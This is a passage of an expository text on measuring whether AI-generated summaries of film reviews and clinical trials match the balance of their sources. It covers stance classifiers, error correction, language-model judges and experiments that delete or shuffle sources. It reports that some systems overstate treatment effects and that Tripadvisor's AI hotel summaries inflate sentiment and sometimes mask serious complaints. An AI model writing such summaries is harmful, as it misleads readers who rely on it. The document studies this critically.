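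How much signal? If both scores come from those 360 reviews, only one set of counts fits them:

| Meta-analysis | RobotReviewer reads "effect" | RobotReviewer reads "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 32 | 81 |
| Not significant | 32 | 215 |

RobotReviewer found an effect in only 28% of the summaries where the meta-analysis had one. When it reported an effect, it was right half the time, compared with 31% for a random pick.

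These counts also include misses caused by the writers' errors, or at least their caution. The ibuprofen review, whose cautious wording RobotReviewer classified as no effect, is either one of the 81 misses or a similar case. To separate these misses from RobotReviewer's own errors, people would have to read the summaries and label the verdict each one conveys.

A weak measure of stance makes systems look alike, so rankings based on its accuracy scores mostly reflect noise. The summarizer PlanSum scored 68.3% with a macro-F1 of 0.414, almost exactly what a system would score by always answering "no effect", yet its accuracy is indistinguishable from that of Cochrane's reviewers. Sampling adds uncertainty of about 5 percentage points either way to an accuracy based on 360 reviews.

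### Correcting a share for known errors

If researchers know how often an instrument errs in each direction, they can correct for it on average. The sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that the instrument reads "effect" when the text does report one. The specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it reads "no effect" when the text reports none. If the true share of texts reporting an effect is $\theta$, the share that the instrument will find is

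$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.60, the specificity is 0.75, and half of a system's summaries really report an effect. The instrument catches 60% of that half, which is 30% of all summaries. It also wrongly flags 25% of the other half, which is another 12.5%. The observed share is 42.5%, and a reader might conclude that the system is reluctant to report effects. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

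$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)} = \frac{0.425 - 0.25}{0.60 - 0.25} = 0.50$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction when a language model does the judging. They also show that an uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and too low when it is above. This threshold is 38% in the worked case. Errors therefore pull every system's measured share towards the same value, which hides differences between systems.

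The correction is less precise than the arithmetic suggests. Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set of hand-labelled texts, and the correction magnifies any error in those estimates. Suppose the 42.5% came from 360 summaries, and the error rates from 200 labelled texts, 100 of each kind. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 48%, which excludes the true value. The corrected interval, calculated with the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, runs from about 27% to 73%, which includes the true value but is too wide to be very useful.

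The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, controls this. It is called Youden's J, and ranges from 0 for an instrument that guesses to 1 for a perfect one. It is also the slope of the observed share against the true share. For RobotReviewer on the Cochrane summaries, the counts above imply a J of about 0.15. If those error rates held for another system, its observed share of "effect" summaries would only range from 13%, if none of its texts matched a significant result, to 28%, if all of them did.

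When the automatic judge is that inaccurate, researchers would get a better estimate from the hand labels alone. Two hundred labelled summaries, drawn at random from the system under study, would estimate a share of 50% to within about 7 percentage points, compared with 23 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which an automatic judge with correction gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above roughly 0.71, and the share must be near 50%. None of the seven language models they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, though the newer models came closer. The condition was met on an easier benchmark.

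Correcting a share also doesn't identify the faulty summaries. A system that reported effects for a third of medical questions, but the wrong third, could still have nearly the right share. Estimating how often verdicts are correct requires labels showing whether each summary matches its own meta-analysis.

### Measuring single claims and aspects

A single score per summary can hide mistakes that cancel out, such as too much praise for the acting and too little for the plot, so some newer measures break the text into parts. Nayeem and Rafiei (2025), whose system *OpinioRAG* summarizes hotel reviews, extract an aspect, an opinion and a sentiment from each source sentence. For example, "The bathroom was clean" becomes (bathroom, clean, +1). They do the same for the generated text, then check whether its aspect, opinion and sentiment agree with those in the source sentences.

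They argue that such metrics don't need validation against human judgement, because they compare matching parts directly. The comparison may be transparent, but that doesn't make the metrics valid, because a language model extracts the parts. If it misreads sarcasm in both the review and the summary, the extracted parts will match even though both are wrong. The check also covers only the sentences that the system retrieved for a given query. If those sentences are mostly complaints about a bathroom that most guests liked, a negative summary passes.

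Opinion prevalence comes closer to measuring the balance of opinion. In the metric that Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposes, a classifier decides whether each review implies each sentence of the summary. For a summary of $n$ sentences, the score is

$$\mathrm{Prev} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k t_k u_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of reviews that imply sentence $k$. The factor $t_k$ is 0 for trivial statements such as "It is a shoe", $u_k$ is 0 for statements that an earlier sentence already implied, and both are otherwise 1.

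For the ten constructed film reviews, the summary containing only praise scores 0.20, while the summary with one widely shared complaint and one shared compliment scores 0.45. The metric thus gives a lower score to a summary built from rare opinions, even if every sentence has support in at least one review.

A summary with a low score may still give the right verdict. Malon found that human-written summaries of eight Amazon reviews scored only 0.22 to 0.24, barely above the 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random from the reviews. A program that greedily chose the most widely shared sentences scored 0.47. Human writers may be bad at counting opinions, as Malon suspects, or they may include rare complaints because buyers want to know about them. The classifier also makes mistakes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.797 against the majority vote of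 three crowdworkers, which is a J of 0.59. The crowdworkers found that sentences in one set of human summaries followed from 33% of the reviews on average, while that set scored 0.24 on the test products. The metric's deductions for trivial and repeated statements explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

Neither metric counts opposition. In Malon's formula, a review that contradicts a claim counts the same as one that never mentions it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label whether each source supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One of its two scores is the share of claims with sources on both sides. The other is the number of contradicting sources divided by the number that take either side, averaged over claims. Three reviews support the claim that the constructed film is good and seven contradict it, so the ratio for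 that claim is 0.7.

With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly detected whether sources conflicted in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors by hand and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the benchmark. The true accuracy may be higher, but because they checked only disagreements, they couldn't find cases where the benchmark and the model made the same mistake. Lower scores are better, and a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. This scoring rewards suitably hedged statements, but it could also reward calling every film's reviews mixed. The counts of supporting and contradicting sources are more useful for judging a verdict, because researchers can compare them with words like "most" and "a few".

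### Language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model that scores a text according to written instructions, usually a rubric that describes what each score means. It needs no special training, and the rubric can cover things that RobotReviewer does not measure, such as whether a summary expresses the right amount of doubt.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), a benchmark of 81 published meta-analyses, used a panel of three such judges. Each judge compared a generated conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. To validate the panel, nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health scored 20 conclusions in each of four conditions, with three people per conclusion. The correlations between the people's and the judges' average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

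The best correlation, 0.81, is based on only twenty conclusions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.57 to 0.92. The annotators, whom the paper calls medical experts, had around two years of experience.

Correlation doesn't make judges interchangeable with people, so Ha and colleagues also ran a Bland–Altman analysis, which takes the difference between the two scores for each text and reports the mean difference and the range expected to contain 95% of differences. People scored the conclusions slightly higher than the judges in all four conditions, by 0.10 to 0.31 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 20 texts a real bias of 0.3 points could easily go undetected. In the condition with the 0.81 correlation, the 95% range was −1.08 to 1.62. A judge panel with that spread can be used to compare averages over many conclusions, but it might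 rate a single mediocre conclusion as good.

Rubric-based judges can catch reversed findings that similarity scores miss. Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in abstracts before giving them to the summarizing models, which then wrote conclusions that contradicted the published ones. The panel of judges scored these conclusions at about 1 out of 5. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning between words in context, gave them about 0.84, practically the same as conclusions from the genuine abstracts. The test didn't cover smaller distortions, such as turning "may help" into "helps", and the rubric scored the overall quality of a conclusion rather than its stance alone.

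Language-model judges also have biases that matter when comparing human and machine summaries. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine language models pairs of summaries of the same article, one by a person and one by a machine, and asked which was better. To limit known biases, they kept the lengths similar, presented every pair in both orders, and counted a preference only if it was the same in both. The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but one model, the preference for machine text grew as the wording of the two summaries diverged, and it extended to summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. When the summaries were similar, judges often picked by position. Larger models tended to prefer the second summary and smaller ones the first.

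Fang and colleagues didn't collect human preferences for the same pairs, so some machine summaries may have deserved to win. The models they used as judges were also small, at 1 to 12 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a systematic bias in much larger models when they assessed their own summaries.

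Human labels don't fully settle such questions either. Min and colleagues had three people check each summary sentence for factual errors and gave them arguments from language models on both sides. Their agreement averaged 0.58 overall and 0.46 for medical literature, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge may therefore well disagree with one annotator about a medical summary and agree with another.

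### Comparing systems fairly

The correction for error rates assumes that these rates are the same for all the texts an instrument classifies. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid even if the calibration texts have a very different share of positives from the texts under study. This suggests that one labelled calibration set could be reused for every system. But the assumption fails if judges rate machine prose more favourably, or if BERT classifies long texts more accurately than short ones.

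*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. It compared two language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, a third model called Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
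|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error while making the result look certain. PPI++, a different estimator, starts from the human-labelled average for one system and uses the judge's scores only to refine it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It ranked the models correctly, but its interval still excluded the true difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same misclassification equation for language-model judges and, according to Fiedler, also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

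DeYoung and colleagues' medical comparison carries the same risk. They suggest that GPT-4 may have outscored the human reviewers because its summaries opened with clear, formulaic statements about whether a treatment works. If RobotReviewer makes fewer errors on such statements than on Cochrane reviewers' carefully hedged ones, GPT-4's advantage may partly reflect how easy its wording is to classify.

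Fiedler advises researchers to state whether such results are raw or corrected, and how they were corrected. They should also report the size and origin of the calibration set, the sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and, for comparisons, the difference in J between systems. If J is low or differs a lot between systems, they should weaken their claims rather than choose the estimator that gives the most appealing result. For summaries, this means people should label the verdicts in a sample from every system, including the human writers. Those labels would also show how often the human summaries depart from the evidence.

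## How closely do summaries match the average of their sources?

DeYoung and colleagues ran fifteen summarization systems on film reviews and fourteen on clinical trials. Nine were general text generators that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the human-written summaries: Pegasus, LED, PRIMERA, two sizes of T5 and four sizes of Flan-T5. Five came from research on opinion summarization: PlanSum, AceSum, QT and two versions of REFLECT. The last was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which got instructions and one worked example instead of fine-tuning.

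The film reviews are short excerpts averaging roughly 31 tokens each, while the medical trial reports are around 400 to 500 tokens each. For the fine-tuned models, the team chose the settings that gave the best ROUGE-1 score. Neither training nor selection directly rewarded these models for getting the overall sentiment or effect right.

### Films

The table gives the results for six of the systems and for the Rotten Tomatoes staff.

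| Writer | Correlation with Tomatometer (r) | R-squared | Typical error (points) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 0.439 | 0.158 | 25 | 0.176 |
| LED | 0.742 | 0.551 | 18 | 0.242 |
| QT | 0.788 | 0.592 | 17 | 0.122 |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.608 | 17 | 0.254 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.611 | 17 | 0.262 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.808 | 12 | 0.166 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.836 | 0.697 | 15 | |

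R-squared is hard to picture, so the fourth column converts it into points on the Tomatometer. The mean squared error that DeYoung and colleagues report for the staff's summaries implies that Tomatometer scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points across films. Someone who read no summaries and guessed the average score for every film would therefore typically miss by 27 points. Someone who guessed from the measured sentiment of each summary, using the best-fitting straight line, would typically miss by

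$$27 \times \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

which is 17 points for Flan-T5-XL.

By this measure, an AceSum summary is barely better than no summary. Flan-T5-XL and the staff differ by only about 2 points, too little for someone reading a single summary to notice. The error that remains in both matters more, because a film that 60% of critics liked could easily come across as one that 45% or 75% liked.

The summaries are somewhat more useful to readers who only want to know which of two films critics preferred. If scores and sentiment roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.783 means that the better-reviewed of two random films has the more positive summary about 79% of the time. The figure is 82% for the staff's summaries and 86% for GPT-4's. All these figures are affected by errors in the BERT model that measured sentiment, so a careful reader might identify the better-reviewed film more often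 from the same summaries.

ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, ranks the systems differently than correlation does. QT comes second on correlation and last on ROUGE-1. It copies representative sentences from the reviews, so it conveys the critics' sentiment without using the staff's wording. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.27 across all fifteen systems, but 0.88 without QT and GPT-4. Word overlap is thus a tolerable guide to how well the other systems convey sentiment, but it badly underrates these two.

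ROUGE-1 scores can be misleading even for similar systems. Flan-T5-Large and the smaller Flan-T5-Base have almost the same ROUGE-1 score (0.248 and 0.247), but the larger model's summaries track the Tomatometer less closely (0.696 against 0.774). DeYoung and colleagues conclude that larger models of the same design can do substantially better. Their results mostly support this, but the two Flan-T5 models are an exception.

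### Clinical trials

For trials, the scores show how well RobotReviewer's readings of the summaries match the meta-analyses.

| Writer | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanSum | 0.414 | 68.3% | 0.177 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.487 | 60.8% | 0.268 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.548 | 58.3% | 0.081 |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 71.4% | 0.212 |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 64.0% | 0.273 |
| Cochrane reviewers | 0.577 | 68.6% | |

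Pegasus has the highest accuracy, but GPT-4 has the highest macro-F1. Only two of the fourteen systems, Pegasus and Flan-T5-Large, were more accurate than a system that always answers "no effect", and both margins are within sampling error. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, doesn't help to choose between the systems either. Flan-T5-XL has the third-highest overlap but the second-lowest macro-F1, while Flan-T5-Small has by far the lowest overlap but the fourth-highest macro-F1.

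DeYoung and colleagues consider these results similar to those for films, with the human writers scoring higher than every system except GPT-4. The ranking holds for macro-F1, but RobotReviewer is too inaccurate for it to mean much. As far as RobotReviewer can measure, a summary's statement that a treatment works is a poor guide to what the meta-analysis found.

### Did GPT-4 beat the human writers?

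GPT-4 was the only system to outscore the Rotten Tomatoes staff, and the only one to outscore Cochrane's reviewers on macro-F1. Both results have possible explanations other than GPT-4 weighing the sources better than people did.

In the film experiment, GPT-4 and the staff had different assignments. The prompt described GPT-4 as a "professional movie critic" and requested an "opinionated summary" in its own words. DeYoung and colleagues arrived at this wording by trial and error, checking the output for five training examples. When they asked only for a summary, GPT-4 summarized each review separately. Adding an example and demanding an opinion both helped. The score therefore depends on this prompt as much as on the model. The prompt also named the film, so GPT-4 could have used information about it from its training data.

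Emphatic writing can raise the correlation between summaries and their sources without any improvement in judgement. Suppose two writers both know exactly how well critics received every film. The sentiment of their summaries has a standard deviation across films of 0.2 for the restrained writer and 0.3 for the emphatic one. If the model measuring sentiment is typically off by 0.1, the restrained writer's summaries will correlate with the critics' reception at 0.89 and the emphatic writer's at 0.95.

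Length can have the same effect. GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens, while the staff's averaged 31. If the measurement model's errors on different sentences were independent, making a text four times as long would halve the overall error, and the restrained writer's score would rise from 0.89 to 0.97. The errors are probably not fully independent, but either mechanism could produce a gap as large as the one between 0.836 and 0.900.

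The staff also write for people who can see the Tomatometer on the same page, so they have less reason to state the verdict and can use their one sentence to explain why critics felt as they did.

A fairer test would give the models and the staff the same instructions and word limit, and ask people to guess the Tomatometer from the results. The fine-tuned systems come closer to that because they were trained on the staff's summaries and so should imitate their length and style. The best of them scored 0.783, well below the staff's 0.836. The film result does show that GPT-4, with this prompt, wrote texts from which a sentiment model could recover the Tomatometer unusually well. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 has better judgement than the staff.

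The medical result is weaker. GPT-4 beat Cochrane's reviewers on macro-F1 but was less accurate, and its score probably comes from a smaller sample. Every other system's accuracy corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 360, the size of the development set, but GPT-4's 64.0% does not. It would fit 64 out of 100, and DeYoung and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 100 inputs in another experiment to save money. With 100 reviews, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about 9 percentage points either way.

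A sample of 100 would also make it possible to work out roughly what happened. GPT-4's two scores most likely mean that RobotReviewer correctly read an effect in 23 summaries and correctly read none in 41. If 31 of the 100 meta-analyses were significant, the same share as in the full set, the comparison with the human writers looks like this:

| | GPT-4 | Cochrane reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that RobotReviewer reads as "effect" | 51% | 18% |
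| Significant effects that it finds in the summaries | 74% | 28% |
| "Effect" readings that match the meta-analysis | 45% | 50% |

On these figures, GPT-4 scored higher on macro-F1 because its summaries reported effects far more often than the reviewers' did. They included most of the real effects, but also many that the meta-analysis didn't support. The exact percentages depend on the sample, but for any plausible mix of results, GPT-4's summaries would still be read as reporting an effect much more often than the reviewers'.

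GPT-4 tends to open with a clear verdict, which fits this pattern, and the prompt encouraged this with an instruction to start with "the conclusions of the review only". The data don't show how much of the difference comes from RobotReviewer's trouble with hedged wording and how much from GPT-4 overstating the evidence.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies address some of the same questions.

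The closest study is by Aghaebe and colleagues, who used the same Rotten Tomatoes data with GPT-5 and smaller models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They had GPT-4.1 score each summary from 1 to 10 instead of correlating sentiment with the Tomatometer. Two of their criteria come close to synthesis: whether a summary preserves positive, negative and mixed stances, and whether it conveys how common each opinion was. No combination of model and method averaged above 7.6 on the first or 7.0 on the second.

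GPT-5 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did well when prompted to fuse all the reviews into one text, while the small Llama models did much worse. Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries of 50 films on which the systems clearly differed, and found that GPT-5 separated majority from minority views most systematically. Similarity to the staff's summaries hardly varied between methods, so it again did not reflect the differences that mattered. These scores can rank systems, but they can't be converted into errors on the Tomatometer.

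Another approach is to skip the summary and ask for the numbers. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, took ten films and ten songs released between July and October 2025, after the models' training data ended. They gave each model 50 YouTube comments per title and asked, for example, what percentage were positive. Their score is 1 minus the total variation distance:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |\hat{p}_k - p_k|$$

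Here $p_k$ is the true share of category $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the model's estimate. If 30% of comments are positive and the model's estimate is 40%, the score is 0.90.

GPT-5.1 averaged 0.930 on questions about overall sentiment or topic, meaning it put about 7% of the comments in the wrong category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.903 and 0.911. Qwen3-32B scored only 0.701, compared with 0.651 for guessing equal shares.

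If a leading model of late 2025 can estimate the balance of 50 opinions this well, a misleading summary from it probably has more to do with how it writes than with an inability to count. But the task was easier than summarizing real reviews. Guo and colleagues removed comments that covered several topics and comments on which their labelling models reached no majority. They also asked for the percentages outright, whereas a model writing a summary has to include the balance without being told to. Even on this easier task, GPT-5.1 was wrong about 14% of the time when asked which sentiment or topic was most common.

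Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, collected the AI summaries that Tripadvisor shows customers for 905 hotels in 21 US cities, along with 96,630 guest reviews. They scored both with VADER, a word-list tool whose sentiment scores run from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. A correlation like the one for films would not detect a constant gap of this kind.

Part of the gap may come from VADER, which adds up the scores of the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total $s$ to $s/\sqrt{s^2+15}$. A total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 11 gives 0.94, so a text can score higher by containing more positive words, even if its tone is the same. If the summaries contain more positive words than a typical review, they will score as more enthusiastic than they are. Quan and Shen list the use of VADER as a limitation.

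The gap between summary and review scores was about 0.2 for good hotels and reached about 0.45 for poor ones, so the summaries made hotels look more alike than the reviews did. The larger gap for poor hotels is hard to attribute to length, because extra length should lower the score of a mostly negative text. The British consumer organization Which? also found individual summaries that were plainly misleading, including ones that masked reports of food poisoning and sexual harassment. Its examples don't establish how often such failures happen.

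Summaries can change the sentiment of even a single source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews one at a time. GPT-4o-mini then classified each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. Only about 2% to 4% of cases switched between positive and negative. Most of the changes were to or from neutral, and the classifier's own mistakes probably account for some of these.

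Academic peer review looks like a good setting for another test, because reviewers often give numerical scores and a senior reviewer then sums up their reports in a meta-review. But researchers have mostly compared generated meta-reviews with the human one rather than with the average score. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025), for instance, sorts the sentiment on each aspect of a paper into five categories and checks whether the generated and human meta-reviews fall into the same one. This method counts a mismatch between "positive" and "strongly positive" the same as a complete reversal.

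The average can also be the wrong target for a summary. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, found that reviewers contradicted each other about a paper's contribution to its field in 65% of cases. They argue that a well-supported objection should count for more than a vague compliment, whichever side has the majority. If one reviewer finds a fatal error in a proof and two others miss it, the average score can be favourable even though the paper is wrong. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), language models often respond to fundamental disagreement between reviewers with "diluted compromises". Such a meta-review might closely match the average score and still be useless to the editor deciding on the paper.

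## Do summaries change when the mix or the order of the sources changes?

A summary can match the average of its reviews without depending on them, for instance if the model's output reflects the film's reputation in its training data. To test whether the summary depends on the reviews, researchers have to keep the film the same and change only the reviews.

Two such changes are useful because we know in advance how a summary should respond. If someone removes favourable reviews, it should become more negative, and how much it moves is its composition sensitivity. If someone shuffles the reviews, its verdict should stay the same, because a mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

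$$G(z_1, \dots, z_n) = G(z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, z_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. Any change in the verdict after a shuffle is therefore an error, and the size of the change is the summary's order sensitivity.

### Deleting reviews from one side

For films with mixed reviews, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, while keeping all the negative ones. They then did the reverse. Each system wrote a new summary for each reduced set.

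If a share $s$ of a film's reviews is positive, deleting a fraction $d$ of the positive ones leaves a share of

$$z(d) = \frac{s(1-d)}{1-sd}$$

For a film whose reviews are 50% positive, the first deletion lowers the positive share only to 47%. Deleting half of the positive reviews lowers it to 33%, and the last deletion lowers it from 9% to 0. The BERT model used to measure sentiment is typically off by about 15 points, so its measurements can show the trend across all the deletions, but not whether a summary responded to one of the small early ones.

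The team fitted a straight line to the measured sentiment of the summaries against the share of positive reviews. A slope of 1 means that sentiment moves point for point with the reviews. The systems' slopes were generally below 1, while the summaries by Rotten Tomatoes staff had a slope of 1. These slopes aren't quite comparable, because the staff wrote one summary per film and never saw the reduced sets, so their slope only reflects differences between films.

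The summaries' sentiment also tended to be either low or high, and it took a large change in the reviews to move a summary from one to the other. Neither the slope nor R-squared detects this well. For example, suppose a hypothetical system writes a summary with a sentiment of 0.2 whenever fewer than half the reviews are positive, and 0.8 otherwise. If the shares of positive reviews are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an R-squared of 0.75. Both values look good, even though the system gives a film that 45% of critics liked the same sentiment as one that 5% liked.

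The table compares R-squared on the original sets of reviews with R-squared on the reduced sets.

| System | Original reviews | Reduced sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 | −0.351 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 | −0.060 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 | −0.036 |
| LED | 0.551 | 0.524 | −0.027 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 | +0.019 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 | +0.042 |
| REFLECT (reinforcement learning version) | 0.225 | 0.294 | +0.069 |

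For films, the "substantial drop in performance" that DeYoung and colleagues report when they alter the inputs is largely confined to GPT-4, which fell from first place to ninth. Someone guessing the share of positive reviews from a GPT-4 summary would typically be off by about 20 percentage points on the reduced sets, compared with 12 on the original ones. Of the other fourteen systems, seven got worse and seven got better, none by more than 0.07.

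Differences in the spread of the targets don't seem to distort the comparison of R-squared across the two datasets. The same quality of response gives a lower R-squared when the targets are closer together, but the spreads here are similar. For a film that starts at 50%, the twenty reduced sets have a standard deviation of about 26 points, almost the same as the 27 points across the original films. A narrower range would also have lowered every system's score.

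We would expect GPT-4's fall if it had relied partly on information about the films from its training, though the experiment can't confirm this. QT can only copy sentences from the reviews, so it has little praise left to use once the positive reviews are gone.

### Removing trials until the result flips

For clinical trials, the team started with 139 Cochrane reviews whose trials conflicted. They ranked the trials in each review by weighted effect size, then removed those whose absence should change the pooled result from significant to not significant, or the reverse.

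The four constructed heart-attack trials have a fixed-effect odds ratio of 0.94, which is not significant. Removing the large trial changes it to 0.74, which is significant. The evidence now supports the drug, but the three remaining reports still describe results that were not significant individually. This is harder than the film test because a summarizer can't get the new verdict from the tone of the reports and has to combine three inconclusive results that agree.

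GPT-4's macro-F1 fell from 0.628 on the original sets to 0.511 on the altered ones. Nine of the other thirteen systems also got worse, three of them by about as much as GPT-4. So "substantial drop" describes the trial results better than the film results, although DeYoung and colleagues also write that the trial scores show "little difference from earlier results".

Chance could account for some of GPT-4's drop from 64.0% accuracy on the original reviews to 53.0% on the altered sets. GPT-4 seems to have been tested on only 100 sets, since both figures are whole percentages, while the other thirteen systems' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers out of 228 altered sets. With a sample of 100, the 11-point drop would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

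PlanSum was the most accurate system on the altered sets, at 74.1%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.442. RobotReviewer still classified nearly all of PlanSum's summaries as reporting no effect. That label was probably correct for most of the altered sets, because removing trials leaves fewer patients and makes a significant result less likely.

Even a good summarizer might do badly on this test. A pooled p-value can go from 0.04 to 0.06 with little change in the evidence, and a slightly more cautious summary would then be sensible. DeYoung and colleagues agree that expressing more uncertainty is desirable, but they still count such a summary as wrong because the finding has changed. RobotReviewer also misses most of the effects that Cochrane reviewers report, so it could easily miss a real change of verdict in a generated summary.

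### Shuffling the sources

In the order experiment, each system except GPT-4 summarized the same sources in 100 random orders. GPT-4 summarized each of 100 inputs in only ten orders.

For films, they measured the sentiment of each summary and subtracted the average for that film. For example, if five orders of a film's sources give summaries with sentiments of 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the average is 0.45 and the centred scores run from −0.10 to +0.10. This let them combine all the films in one histogram. If a system ignored order, all its centred scores would be zero, but most systems' scores were spread fairly widely.

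Some of that spread must come from the BERT model, because reordering the sources also changes a summary's wording, and the model's scores for individual summaries are unreliable. The histogram therefore overstates how much the summaries' verdicts change.

For trials, the reading is either "effect" or "no effect", so the team recorded the fraction $p$ of orders in which a summary reported an effect and computed the entropy:

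$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 if every order gives the same answer and a maximum of 1 bit if the answers split evenly. If the summaries from 30 of 100 orders report an effect, entropy is 0.88 bits. A single exception among 100 gives 0.08 bits. The team computed entropy for reviews whose meta-analysis found a significant effect. Entropy measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a system that reported no effect in all 100 orders would also score 0.

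QT, PlanSum and GPT-4 varied least, though the team tested QT only on film reviews. The team says that QT groups similar sentences from all the reviews and picks representative ones regardless of order, and that PlanSum's design makes it almost as insensitive to order. They attribute GPT-4's stability to its overall quality.

The low scores of PlanSum and GPT-4 are less impressive than they look. PlanSum's summaries of trials hardly ever report an effect, so its answer has little chance to change. GPT-4 was tested on only ten orders, so it had fewer chances to be inconsistent. If a system reported an effect in 3% of all possible orders, a test of ten random orders would miss this inconsistency 74% of the time, while a test of 100 would miss it only 5% of the time.

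GPT-4's film summaries changed little when the order of the reviews changed, as they should, but in the deletion test they also tracked changes in the mix of reviews poorly. Both results would be expected if the summaries relied heavily on the film's reputation. Of the three systems that were stable under reordering, only QT also tracked the deletions well. However, its summaries consist of copied sentences, so they can't indicate how many critics held each view.

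### Which sources a summary draws on

Most later studies of source order measure which sources a summary resembles, covers or reports accurately, rather than whether its verdict changes. For example, a model that always starts with the first review it was given might write "The acting is superb, but the plot makes no sense" for one order and "The plot makes no sense, but the acting is superb" for the other. The emphasis is different, but both summaries convey a mixed verdict.

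*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of a set. The overview was closer in meaning to an article, as measured by BERTScore, when that article came first, whatever its stance. Scores were 0.02 to 0.04 higher for the first position than for the second and third, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores.

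Two other measures, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and SummaC, which estimates whether the source supports the summary's sentences, showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Ma concludes that the model adopts the vocabulary and argument of the first article. That may be right, but none of the three measures shows whether an overview favoured one side, since an overview could borrow more phrases from the first article and still represent all three articles fairly.

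Documents in the middle of the input are a more common concern than late ones. *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sets of 100 synthetic documents in which the same facts recurred, and most models favoured information near the top or bottom. This result is about coverage, but a summary can also mention a middle document and get it wrong.

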